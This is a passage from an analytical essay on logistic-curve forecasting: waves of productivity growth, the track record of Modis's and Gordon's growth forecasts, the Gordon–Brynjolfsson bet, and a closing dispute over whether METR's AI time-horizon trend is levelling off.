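The match is close, and it shows that a slowdown need not mean a technology's gains are over. An economist who decided in 1932, after eight years of slow productivity growth, that the earlier technologies were finished would have missed the growth that came next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the gains from one general-purpose technology can arrive in several waves, though they add that past waves don't guarantee another.

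The overlay cannot be used to predict when productivity growth will speed up. If the computer era had followed the same timing as the electricity era, a second surge would have begun in about 2013, but output per hour in US business outside farming grew by no more than 1.4% in any year from 2013 to 2018.

The earlier era is also hard to interpret. The slowdown of 1924–32 overlapped with the Great Depression, and the second surge coincided with the recovery, when firms could raise output quickly with underused workers and machines. Because the earlier record covers two technologies, the growth of the 1930s may owe more to trucks and roads than to a second round of electrification. David and Wright's figures for manufacturing show fast growth up to 1929. Manufacturing was only part of the economy, so both accounts can be right, but the date an economist gives for the end of the surge would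 depend on which series they used.

Gordon sees one wave of productivity growth where Syverson sees several. In *U.S. Economic Growth since 1870*, Gordon (1999) calculated the growth of multifactor productivity, another name for TFP, between "normal" years to skip over the Depression and the world wars. The first column of figures below shows his "one big wave". The second column shows the same periods after he corrected for changes in workers' skills, the mix of buildings and equipment, and how long firms kept their machines.

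| Period | Standard TFP growth (% a year) | Corrected TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871–1891 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 1891–1913 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| 1913–1928 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 1928–1950 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| 1950–1964 | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| 1964–1972 | 2.07 | 1.69 |
| 1972–1979 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 1979–1988 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 1988–1996 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Gordon's main explanation was that the inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries mattered more than any since. He grouped them into electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemistry (including plastics and drugs), and communications and entertainment. In *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth* (2000), he added that limits on immigration and imports had temporarily raised wages and, through them, productivity growth. He believed the wave was a unique event that nobody then alive would see again.

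Some of Gordon's disagreement with Syverson comes from how each divides up time. Gordon's 1928–50 period includes the Depression, the 1930s recovery and a world war, so it cannot show an eight-year pause. Syverson's yearly record shows pauses, but some of them are business cycles. They disagree much more about the future. Gordon thinks computers are a weaker technology whose contribution was always going to be small and brief. He later described the 1995–2004 recovery as temporary, in *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article*, and took the weak growth after 2004 as a sign that the main effects of the digital revolution were largely complete. Syverson leaves open whether more gains will come.

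Records from other countries suggest that waves of productivity growth depend on adoption as well as invention. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, studied 13 countries and found two waves, a large one after the inventions of the late nineteenth century and a small one from computing. The large wave reached the United States between the wars but other countries only after the Second World War, long after the same inventions were available to firms there.

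The computing wave was uneven too. Bergeaud and colleagues found that the trend in productivity growth turned upwards in the United States in the mid-1990s but downwards in the euro area, although firms in both places could buy the same computers. Knowing exactly where computing stood on its S-curve would therefore not have been enough to forecast productivity growth in both places.

### How successive curves add up to steady growth

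In the previous section's formula, one technology adds a hump to productivity growth and then nothing more. Long-run growth can still be fairly steady if new technologies keep arriving. Suppose that each one eventually adds G to the logarithm of output per hour, and that their midpoints come T years apart. Every hump adds up to G over its lifetime, and one new hump begins every T years, so

average contribution to growth = G/T

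The steepness k does not appear in this formula because faster adoption produces the same gain in fewer years, which changes how uneven growth is but not its average. The table uses G = 0.15 and k = 0.4, as before, and gives the contributions in percentage points a year.

| Years between midpoints | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.72 |
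| 20 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.50 |

If a new technology arrives every ten years, growth stays between 1.3 and 1.7 points, and the quarterly swings in the data would completely hide the waves. Total growth continues even though each technology eventually levels off. If a new technology arrives only every thirty years, growth almost disappears between waves, although each technology is as good and spreads as fast as in the ten-year case.

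In these terms, Gordon's argument is mostly about G, which he thinks was far larger for electricity and the combustion engine than for computers. *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* is about T. It treats IT as a sequence of technologies, each of which brings economy-wide gains as it spreads, and argues that sustained growth comes from exploiting one after another.

Modis considers a handover ideal when the old process is about 90% complete and the new one 3%. The growth rates of successive curves then add up to a regular wave. On a logistic curve, this spacing puts the midpoints 5.7/k years apart, or about 14 years when k is 0.4. With G at 0.15, the contribution to growth would still swing between about 0.6 and 1.5 points a year.

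At the handover, the old technology would still be adding 0.54 points a year and the new one only 0.17. A forecaster who looked only at productivity would see a boom fading and could easily miss the technology about to replace it. To find it, they would have to look among technologies that few firms used yet, most of which never become important.

### The limits of a single technology

The record for the fastest aircraft shows how people can exceed the limits of a single technology. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the record as a series of three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Engineers improved each until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. An analyst could have correctly calculated the maximum speed of propeller aircraft and still badly underestimated how fast people would fly.

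The last curve, however, flattened with ramjets at about 3,500 km/h. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody had enough economic reason or official support to develop anything faster. So engineering limits can explain why one technology stops improving, but a successor also depends on someone being willing to pay for it.

Even the assumption that a single technology improves along an S-curve is doubtful. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They found that technologies usually improved in irregular jumps separated by waits. Using their model, they estimated that the average wait was nearly 20 years for incandescent lamps and a little over one year for magnetic storage.

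They then hid the last five years of data for 25 technologies and tried to predict it. The table gives the median error for each method.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Jumps and waits | 0.20 |
| Assume no change | 0.24 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 |
| Bass curve | 0.28 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 |
| Exponential curve | 0.45 |

All the S-curves did worse than the assumption that nothing would change. When Sood and colleagues gave the models extra information, such as each technology's age and number of rivals, the model of jumps and waits was the most accurate for ten technologies and the logistic curve for five.

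A five-year test is short and favors a forecast of no change, because the best product on sale often stays the same for years. Irregular jumps could still trace a rough S over half a century. But a forecaster who sees performance flatten for a few years cannot tell from that alone whether the technology has reached its ceiling or will jump again.

The exponential curve's poor score seems to conflict with Benson and Magee, who treat performance as improving at a steady percentage rate. Both findings may be right if they are about different things. The performance available for some purpose, such as storing data, can rise steadily as one technology takes over from another, even if each technology stalls and jumps.

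Growth in the whole economy depends on the current technology's ceiling, when the next technology begins, and how much that technology adds. Data on the current technology contain little information about the next one's timing or contribution.

### Dating waves after the fact

Anyone can divide a century of productivity growth into waves once it is over. An analyst with enough waves to choose from can call a slowdown a pause or an ending, and decides which after seeing what came next. Modis reports that when he suggested to Cesare Marchetti that anything that grows will fit a logistic curve, Marchetti agreed and joked that anything that begins and ends would too.

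The list of general-purpose technologies is an example of this freedom. Some economists have included lasers, the factory system and flexible manufacturing alongside steam and electricity. David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

Economists have changed their dating of even the biggest wave's peak. In Gordon's standard figures, TFP grew fastest in 1950–64. His corrected figures of 1999 kept that peak but showed growth in 1928–50 no faster than in 1913–28. After further corrections, his 2010 paper put the fastest growth in American history in 1928–50. If economists have to redate a peak decades later, they are unlikely to date a current one precisely.

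The same freedom lets optimists defend almost any technology. The Moscow Times' *Rumors of the End of US Growth Exaggerated* (2013), a reply to Gordon, asks what would have happened if economists had stopped measuring the effects of electricity 45 years after Edison's power station opened. Factories were then only starting to learn what electric power could do, and the home-appliance industry was just beginning. This is a fair warning against giving up on a technology too soon, but, like the J-curve argument, it doesn't specify how long to wait.

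Predictions made in advance are the best defence against hindsight, and their record here is mixed. In 1990, five years before the productivity surge, David compared the computer with electricity and correctly implied that the gains would come late, although he gave no date. In 1999 he and Wright saw signs that a phase of faster TFP growth was coming, and the surge lasted about five more years before growth halved. David defended the comparison again in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, against critics who thought that electrification and computerisation had little in common. *General Purpose Technologies*, a study of both eras, gives the critics some support. It found that firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than computers and that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

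Comparisons between industries offer evidence that does not depend on where a wave begins or ends. If electricity caused the surge of the 1920s, the industries that electrified most should have gained most. David and Wright found that industries that had electrified more of their power raised their output per unit of capital by more, and that this link grew stronger as the decade went on. Economists can run this test while a boom is still under way, but it measures only relative gains, so they cannot use it to tell how much the whole economy gained or how long the gains will last.

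## Forecasts that growth would level off, and how they fared

Economists can redraw a past wave of growth to fit what came next, but they can't do that to a published forecast that gives a number and a date. Few forecasts of a plateau in growth are specific enough to check against what happened. Modis, the physicist who had fitted thousands of logistic curves, made the most specific one. Gordon made the best-known one without fitting any such curves.

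### A ceiling on American income

Modis (2013), in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, fitted logistic curves to about 80 years of data on US GDP per person, ending in 2012. GDP per person is output per hour multiplied by average hours worked per person. Since hours cannot rise forever, a ceiling on either GDP per person or output per hour implies a ceiling on the other. Modis chose a logistic mainly because it fitted the data so well, which is weak evidence because many other curves fit the same data.

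He fitted one curve to real GDP per person, at 2005 prices, and another to nominal GDP per person, at each year's prices. Both used the usual formula plus a constant C, which moves the whole curve up or down to make up for missing early data.

| | Real GDP per person | Nominal GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling L | $85,004 | $63,406 |
| Steepness k | 0.029 | 0.086 |
| Midpoint t0 | late 2005 | mid-1998 |
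| 90% range for the midpoint | 1991–2020 | 1995–2000 |
| Constant C | −$1,631 | $430 |
| Share of the curve complete at the end of 2012 | 55.2% | 77.6% |

Calculating a value for 2025 from the real curve takes two steps. Modis numbers each year by its end, so his midpoint of 2004.832 falls in late 2005.

share complete = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.029035 × (2025 − 2004.832))) = 0.642

GDP per person = 0.642 × $85,004 − $1,631 ≈ $53,000

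The official figures come from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online statistics database. Dividing its *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* by its *Population* and converting to 2005 prices gives output per person of about $56,900 for 2025. Modis's curve does not reach that level until 2032. The table adds two simple exponential curves, which assume that income keeps growing at its average past rate. All four rows start from about $45,200 in 2012.

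| | GDP per person in 2025 (2005 dollars) | Growth since 2012 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 56,900 | 25.9 |
| Modis's logistic curve | 53,000 | 17.0 |
| Exponential at the 1929–2012 rate (2.1% a year) | 59,300 | 31.2 |
| Exponential at the 1992–2012 rate (1.6% a year) | 55,400 | 22.7 |

Both exponential curves were more accurate than Modis's logistic curve, which was about 7% too low. The long-run exponential was 4% too high, and the exponential based on the latest 20 years was under 3% too low.

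The ranking depends on the starting year, however. In 2012 the US economy was still recovering from the recession of 2008–09, so some of the growth after 2012 was recovery that a smooth curve could not show. Between 2007, the last year before the recession, and 2025, Modis's curve and official GDP per person both rose by 25.5%, while growth at the 1929–2012 rate would have produced 46%. Modis was right that Americans would not return to their earlier growth path, but the exact match is partly luck, because his curve rose too fast through the recession and too slowly after it.

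Growth since 2012 does not look like the approach to a ceiling. On the logistic curve, growth slows from 1.3% a year in 2012 to 1.1% in 2025, but growth in the official figures averaged 1.8% a year both from 2012 to 2019 and from 2019 to 2025. It was still 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita*. A one-off loss in the recession, followed by steady growth from a lower level, fits these figures better than an S-curve does.

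The nominal curve did much worse, although it had looked much more secure. It was more than three-quarters complete, and its midpoint had a range of only five years. With the constant added, its ceiling was about $63,800. According to FRED's *Gross domestic product per capita*, the US figure passed that level in 2019, at $65,171, and reached $90,012 in 2025, when the curve implies $58,400. Modis had noticed that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2013–17 were rising out of his 90% band, but he kept to his curve.

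He also divided the nominal curve by the real one to forecast the price level, and he expected prices to start drifting down soon. The two curves imply that prices would be about half a per cent higher in 2025 than in 2012, but prices across the economy rose by about 38%.

The forecast probably failed because the slowdown in nominal growth after the late 1970s came mostly from falling inflation. A logistic fit cannot distinguish falling inflation from a saturating market, so it extrapolated the decline in growth towards zero. The same error can occur with any series that combines two processes, such as revenue from a new technology, which combines prices and quantities.

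Modis allowed that growth in rich countries could resume after a disaster of unprecedented size, or after a change of "species", the exception he had also made for Microsoft. His example was Germany, which the Second World War moved from one logistic curve to another. US growth was already well above his curve in the seven years before the pandemic, so treating the pandemic as such a disaster would not explain that gap.

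### Japan, China and India

Modis thought that Japan supported his case even better than the United States. Japan's nominal GDP per person had traced a whole S-curve, levelling off at about 4 million yen in the early 1990s, and had hardly grown for twenty years. He saw no uncertainty in this fit, but said that a rise that continued well beyond 2017 would count against it.

The rise continued. Japan's nominal GDP passed 600 trillion yen in 2024, which is about 4.9 million yen per person and roughly a fifth above his ceiling. Much of the recent increase came from inflation, as in the United States. The plateau lasted for more than two decades, but a complete S-curve did not guarantee that it would be permanent.

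For China and India he estimated a range for the ceiling instead of fitting one, because their growth was still too close to exponential. He reckoned that a logistic curve falls visibly below its early exponential once it reaches about a fifth of its ceiling. Neither country's growth had yet done this, which meant their ceilings had to be at least five times the current level. He based the upper limit on an analogy with seedlings, which are most likely to die before they reach 5 to 10% of their final size. He assumed that both economies had survived that stage, so their ceilings could be at most about ten times the current level.

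It is too early to judge this forecast. Nominal GDP per person in both countries has more than doubled since 2012, which is consistent with every ceiling in the range and with no ceiling at all. The range also differed between versions of the paper. A preprint of Modis's paper put the ceilings at 7 to 15 times then-current levels, so a country that stopped at six times would refute the preprint's forecast and confirm the published one.

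### Gordon's forecasts

Gordon expected a slowdown because he thought the great inventions happen only once, an argument that doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. He told Marketplace (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025) that smartphones and apps are minor compared with having "trucks instead of horses" or aeroplanes instead of trains.

Gordon made his first detailed forecast in *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), using precedents from the previous 7, 20 and 116 years to project growth from 2007 to 2027. He expected output per hour to grow 2.05% a year in business outside farming and 1.7% in the whole economy. He expected GDP per person to grow 1.5% a year, compared with 2.17% between 1929 and 2007. That would be the slowest rise in American living standards over any two decades since George Washington became president.

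Gordon then became more pessimistic. In 2012 he published a calculation that started from the 1.8% annual growth in GDP per person of the two decades before 2007 and subtracted the effects of a series of "headwinds". In the passage that Equitable Growth reprinted, the retirement of the baby boomers lowers the rate to 1.6%, and weak progress in education lowers it further. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon (2014) forecast that over the 25 to 40 years after 2007, output per hour across the whole economy would grow by 1.3% a year and GDP per person by 0.9%. Real income per person for the bottom 99% of earners would grow by only 0.4% a year.

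The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) provides most of the data needed to assess these forecasts. Business productivity grew 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and 2.3% a year from then until the third quarter of 2026. The average over the whole period was about 1.8% a year.

| Forecast | Measure | Forecast (% a year) | Outcome so far (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
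| 2010, for 2007–27 | Business productivity | 2.05 | 1.8 |
| 2010, for 2007–27 | GDP per person | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2014, for 25–40 years after 2007 | Whole-economy productivity | 1.3 | about 1.4 |
| 2014, for 25–40 years after 2007 | GDP per person | 0.9 | 1.3 |

*(The whole-economy outcome is an estimate. It assumes that the whole economy lags behind business by 0.35 points, the gap in Gordon's own 2010 forecast.)*

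In 2010 Robert Gordon, the best-known pessimist about American growth, forecast productivity growth that now looks too high. Output per hour would have to rise at roughly 6% a year until the end of 2027 for his forecast to come true. But he was much closer than anyone who expected GDP per person to return to its old growth rate of 2.17% a year, and his central claim that growth would be historically slow has held up.

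Robert Gordon's 2014 forecast that US GDP per person would grow 0.9% a year from 2007 has so far been too low. By 2025, GDP per person had already risen slightly more than that rate would have produced by 2032. The forecast could still prove right over the longer period to 2047, because growth of about 0.6% a year from now on would bring the average down to 0.9%. But from 2013 to 2025, the years after his data ended, GDP per person grew 1.8% a year, twice the rate he forecast.

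The revision made the forecast worse. Gordon had not changed his theory of great inventions between 2010 and 2014, but he had seen several more years of weak growth. The theory that later inventions are smaller implies slower growth but not how much slower, so his forecast rate seems to have come partly from recent growth.

### The bet on the 2020s

Gordon later bet on his pessimism against Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson wagered that output per hour in US private business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. They registered the bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, with $400 at stake, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that the bet was more about reputation.

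McAfee sets out both arguments in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026). Gordon pointed out that productivity had grown only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to speed up by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson argued that AI is a general-purpose technology that also speeds up discovery, though he warned that a J-curve dip might come first. McAfee is not neutral, since he and Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps firms adopt AI.

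Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, and he wins if it grows about 0.8% a year or more over the little more than three years left. Even a return to the 1.5% of 2007–19 would leave an average of about 2.0% for the decade. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 14 people answering *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* together gave him a 66% chance, which looks low given these figures. A bad recession or a large downward revision of the data could still make him lose.

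If Brynjolfsson wins, the result will not show that AI caused the growth. Business productivity has grown 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the rate he needs to win is below the long-run average. Brynjolfsson already sees AI raising productivity in the data. Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve idea with him and co-founded the company, thinks this gain probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to appear in economy-wide figures. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told Marketplace in March 2025 that AI's effect on the whole economy still looked negligible.

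The bet also shows how far Gordon's expectations had fallen. In 2010 he forecast growth of 2.05% a year on nearly the same measure for a period that included most of the 2020s, and if he had still believed that, he would have had no reason to take the bet.

### Nobel prizes, oil and solar power

One of the shorter episodes was a real success, and the others repeat the same few mistakes. Some of these examples come from writers who were collecting failures to warn against S-curves, so the failure rate among them is weak evidence about S-curve forecasts in general.

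Modis fitted a logistic curve to the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later the forecast was 18% too low. B. Golden and P. Zantek criticised the forecast in a 2004 article on inaccurate logistic forecasts of Nobel prizes. Modis replied in his 2007 paper that he had been unlucky, and that the error was within the 20% his tables allowed.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but his 20% is the expected error in the final ceiling, and a count only ten years ahead should be easier to forecast. His forecast was also too low, as one would expect from his own rule about low-ceiling bias, even though he had adjusted his fit to counter that bias. One miss of this size proves little, but several on the same side would be hard to attribute to luck, and his forecasts of American income were also too low from 2012 onwards.

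The successful forecast was of American oil production. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that the total oil extracted from a region follows an S-curve. Annual output then peaks when half the recoverable oil is gone, so a geological estimate of the total is enough to date the peak. According to Sandberg and colleagues, he predicted that US production would peak around 1970, and it did.

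His total, however, included only the oil that companies could recover with the methods and prices he could foresee. Shale drilling later opened up deposits he had left out, and American output passed its 1970 record in the late 2010s. The forecast therefore held for about four decades, which is a good record for one made 14 years before the peak. But anyone in 2000 who took this success as proof of a permanent ceiling would have been badly mistaken.

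Hubbert also predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. It did not, and many later forecasts of an imminent peak have failed too. Sandberg and colleagues plotted many of these by the year each was made, and production kept rising past one predicted date after another, though they note that not every forecast came from a fitted curve. The case is awkward for S-curves because the conditions were so favourable, with plentiful data and everyone agreeing that the amount of oil is finite.

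COVID-19 forecasts failed faster. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 article that forecast a peak in late October 2020 and 14.12 million infections in total. When they wrote, about a year later, there had already been at least ten times as many cases. Fits to the Chinese outbreaks worked well, but they were made after those outbreaks had ended.

Official forecasts of solar power made the same error without fitting a logistic curve. The International Energy Agency's yearly World Energy Outlook bases its projections on a model of the energy system. According to Astral Codex Ten, each edition forecast that growth in solar installations would level off at about the time of writing, but each year growth continued at the same pace. United Nations projections of birth rates made a similar error in countries where births were falling. They repeatedly showed the fall slowing down, but the actual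 rate kept dropping.

Assuming that growth will not level off can be just as serious a mistake. In the tests by Jakhmola and colleagues described earlier, the exponential forecasts had larger errors, in percentage points, than the logistic ones for both wind and solar. The simple S-curves that forecast best in Meade and Islam's telephone test had favourable conditions, because many countries already had long histories of telephone use and a telephone in every home was a natural limit.

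### How ordinary trend forecasts did

S-curve forecasts of economic growth have a poor record, but so do most long-range growth forecasts. The usual alternative is to assume that growth will continue at its recent average. The same FRED series allow a rough test of this rule. For each year in the table, the forecast for growth in real GDP per person over the next ten years is its average over the previous twenty.

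| Year of forecast | Forecast (% a year) | Outcome over ten years (% a year) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2.06 | 2.46 | −0.40 |
| 1985 | 2.23 | 1.81 | +0.42 |
| 1995 | 2.13 | 2.35 | −0.22 |
| 2005 | 2.08 | 0.78 | +1.30 |
| 2015 | 1.56 | 1.80 | −0.24 |

The average error is about half a percentage point a year. Four of the five errors are smaller than that, and the large one comes from the financial crisis. Five forecasts are a small sample, and the rule has an advantage because it uses revised data that nobody had at the time.

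Modis's real curve implied growth of 1.2% a year from 2012 to 2025, but actual growth was 1.8%. That miss of 0.6 points is slightly worse than the simple rule's average, and the rule would have missed by only 0.2 if applied in 2012. Gordon's 2010 forecast for GDP per person was 0.2 points too high and his 2014 forecast was 0.4 points too low, so he did about as well as the rule usually does. Modis's nominal curve was too low by about 3 points a year, which is far worse than extending the trend of the previous twenty years would have been. That method gave $82,000 for 2025.

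Professional forecasters have not clearly done better. An IMF article summarises a study by Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara of consensus forecasts of GDP growth six to ten years ahead, for 38 economies that produce about 90% of the world's output. Up to 2018, these forecasts were too high by an average of 1.2 percentage points a year, and forecasts three years ahead were too high by 0.7 points. World growth fell short of the forecast made a decade earlier in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010.

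The consensus forecasts' error of 1.2 points is twice the size of Modis's on real GDP, but that doesn't show his method was twice as good. The consensus forecasts covered poor countries as well as rich ones, and they predicted total GDP, which includes the effect of population. Most of the years scored also came during or after the worst financial crisis in decades, which was already in the data when Modis made his forecast.

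The direction of the errors is more informative than their size, because forecasters erred in the direction of recent growth. Kose and colleagues found that long-term forecasts become more optimistic after a run of strong growth, and the consensus forecasts for 2008 onwards, which were too optimistic, came after such a run. Modis and the later Gordon wrote after a run of weak growth and were too pessimistic. The US Congressional Budget Office, which fits no S-curves, also became more pessimistic after weak growth. It cut its 2016 forecast of 1.8% annual productivity growth over ten years, according to MIT's research group on the digital economy (MIT IDE, 2019). Business productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, so the cut probably moved the forecast the wrong way.

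In 2017 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts and the statistician Terence Mills examined how well the recent trend in US total factor productivity predicts later growth. They estimated that trend growth had drifted slowly downwards over about fifty years, but found that the recent trend was a poor guide to medium-term growth, which varied a great deal and was hard to predict. They concluded that weak recent growth was no reason for technology optimists to concede to the pessimists. The same caution applies to logistic curves, which can produce a more pessimistic forecast from the same data. A trend line fitted after ten bad years forecasts more years like them, but a logistic curve can forecast a permanent ceiling on productivity.

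## The dispute over whether AI capability is levelling off

A logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, can model both a nation's income and a technology's performance. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted one to the abilities of AI models and found that the period of fastest progress had already ended.

If they were right, forecasting AI's effect on productivity would be much easier. Better models raise G, the total gain that adoption can eventually deliver. In the earlier example, AI could do tasks that account for 40% of wages, paid off in 50% of them and saved 25% on each, for a gain of about 5%. If better models raised those numbers to 60%, 70% and 35%, the gain would be nearly 15%. A forecaster who predicted adoption perfectly but assumed the models would not improve would underestimate the gain by a factor of about three.

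### METR's time horizon

Most of the dispute is about one chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the chart's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program checks the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task:

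chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with an h of one hour and a β of 0.6 would succeed on about 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks. (This curve is also logistic, in the logarithm of t, but it describes one model's results, not progress over time.)

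In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer who did not know the project could do in two hours. Models usually finish faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. From 2019 to early 2025 the points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizon grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months.

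METR rejects a logistic trend as a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because tiny changes in early data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. Early logistic fits are known to be unstable in this way, which is a good reason not to forecast with them but does not make the fit poor.

### A midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve with a free ceiling to METR's figures for 15 models that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They got a midpoint of 6 June 2025. METR's researchers had tried the same kind of curve in their 2025 paper and reported a midpoint far in the future.

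The newer models and the way each team measured errors may each explain part of the disagreement. Low-ceiling bias also tends to produce a midpoint a few months before the last observation.

Ge and colleagues then proposed a model with two parts. They argued that base capability, which comes from training on more data with larger models, had flattened because scaling had become too expensive. Reasoning then kept progress going. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, learn to work through a problem in written steps before they answer. In simplified notation, the model is

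horizon = γ1 · B · (1 + γ2 · R)

where B and R are logistic curves for base capability and reasoning, γ1 and γ2 set their weights, and R counts only for models that reason. The fit put the midpoint of B at 21 November 2024 and that of R at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper's date. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

### How several S-curves can look like an exponential

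To support this model, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a product of k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and a steepness of 1, whose midpoints are evenly spaced, at least 2 units of time apart. Well before the first midpoint, the product grows exponentially at rate k. After the last midpoint, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. In between, they describe progress as exponential with a decaying rate.

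The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve with a steepness of 1 is the fraction of its ceiling still to fill. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the growth rate of the product of several of these is roughly the number of curves that have not yet flattened. The table shows this for three curves with midpoints at times 4, 8 and 12.

| Time | Growth rate of the product |
|---|---|
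| 0 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 2.48 |
| 8 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.02 |

By the second midpoint growth has already halved, so a logarithmic plot would bend downward long before the last curve flattened. METR's chart instead bent upward, with recent horizons doubling in a little over four months, compared with seven months over the longer period.

The two-part model can behave differently from the theorem because of the 1 inside its bracket. A component that doesn't exist yet multiplies capability by 1, and once mature it multiplies capability by a larger number. If such components arrive at regular intervals, the logarithm of capability rises in steps that roughly follow a straight line, and this can continue until new components stop arriving. Successive technologies in the wider economy follow the same pattern. Continued growth then depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning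 is coming, a question Ge and colleagues leave to people with knowledge of the field. They also say that the assumption that components multiply still needs substantial work to validate.

### What the errors can and cannot compare

Ge and colleagues scored each curve by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's horizons in minutes.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error |
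|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons | 27 |
| Two-part model with logistic curves | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

The logistic scores twelve times better than METR's exponential only because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising the score itself, the squared error in minutes. METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every model equal weight. In squared minutes, a 20% miss for GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, counts almost 1,200 times as much as a 20% miss for GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

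The difference between the two curves is also fragile, because it is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model. An average of 340 over 15 models totals about 5,100, roughly the square of a single 71-minute miss. A METR researcher puts the usual error in METR's measurements at about a factor of two in each direction, which for GPT-5 means anything from about 70 minutes to four and a half hours.

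Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's curve. But fitting to logarithms isn't neutral either, because it gives GPT-2, whose horizon might be half a second or three seconds, as much weight as GPT-5.

The small error lets us estimate roughly where the single logistic levels off. The squared errors average 27 and total about 410, so the curve cannot miss any model by more than about 20 minutes. The curve was therefore no higher than about 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out, and lower at its midpoint two months earlier. The ceiling is twice the midpoint level, so it is at most a little over five hours.

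### Four trends that fit equally well

A more direct test is to fit several trends to the same data in the same way. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did this with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Moss treated AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. He modelled a task's difficulty as depending on the logarithm of the time humans need for it, plus a random amount, because tasks of equal length are not equally hard.

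Moss modelled ability over time using four alternative trends. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them, but their forecasts were far apart, as the table shows. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which connects it with AI that could automate coding.

| Trend in ability | Growth of the horizon | Reaches one month (average estimate) | Reaches 125 years (95% range) |
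|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | Faster than exponential, on these data | January 2028 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss warns that even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the human times as exact. Fitting a trend that becomes infinite on some date was no more informative about the future, because the estimate of that date barely moved from what Moss had assumed before looking at the data.

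A METR researcher replied that the chart goes back to 2019 and that the less regular trends would probably fit the early models badly. Moss refitted all four to the full record and found that their scores differed by only about 3 points, though no smooth trend fit the change of pace around 2024 well. The data of early 2026 were therefore consistent with a ceiling if it was high enough, but they did not particularly support one at five hours.

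### What later models did

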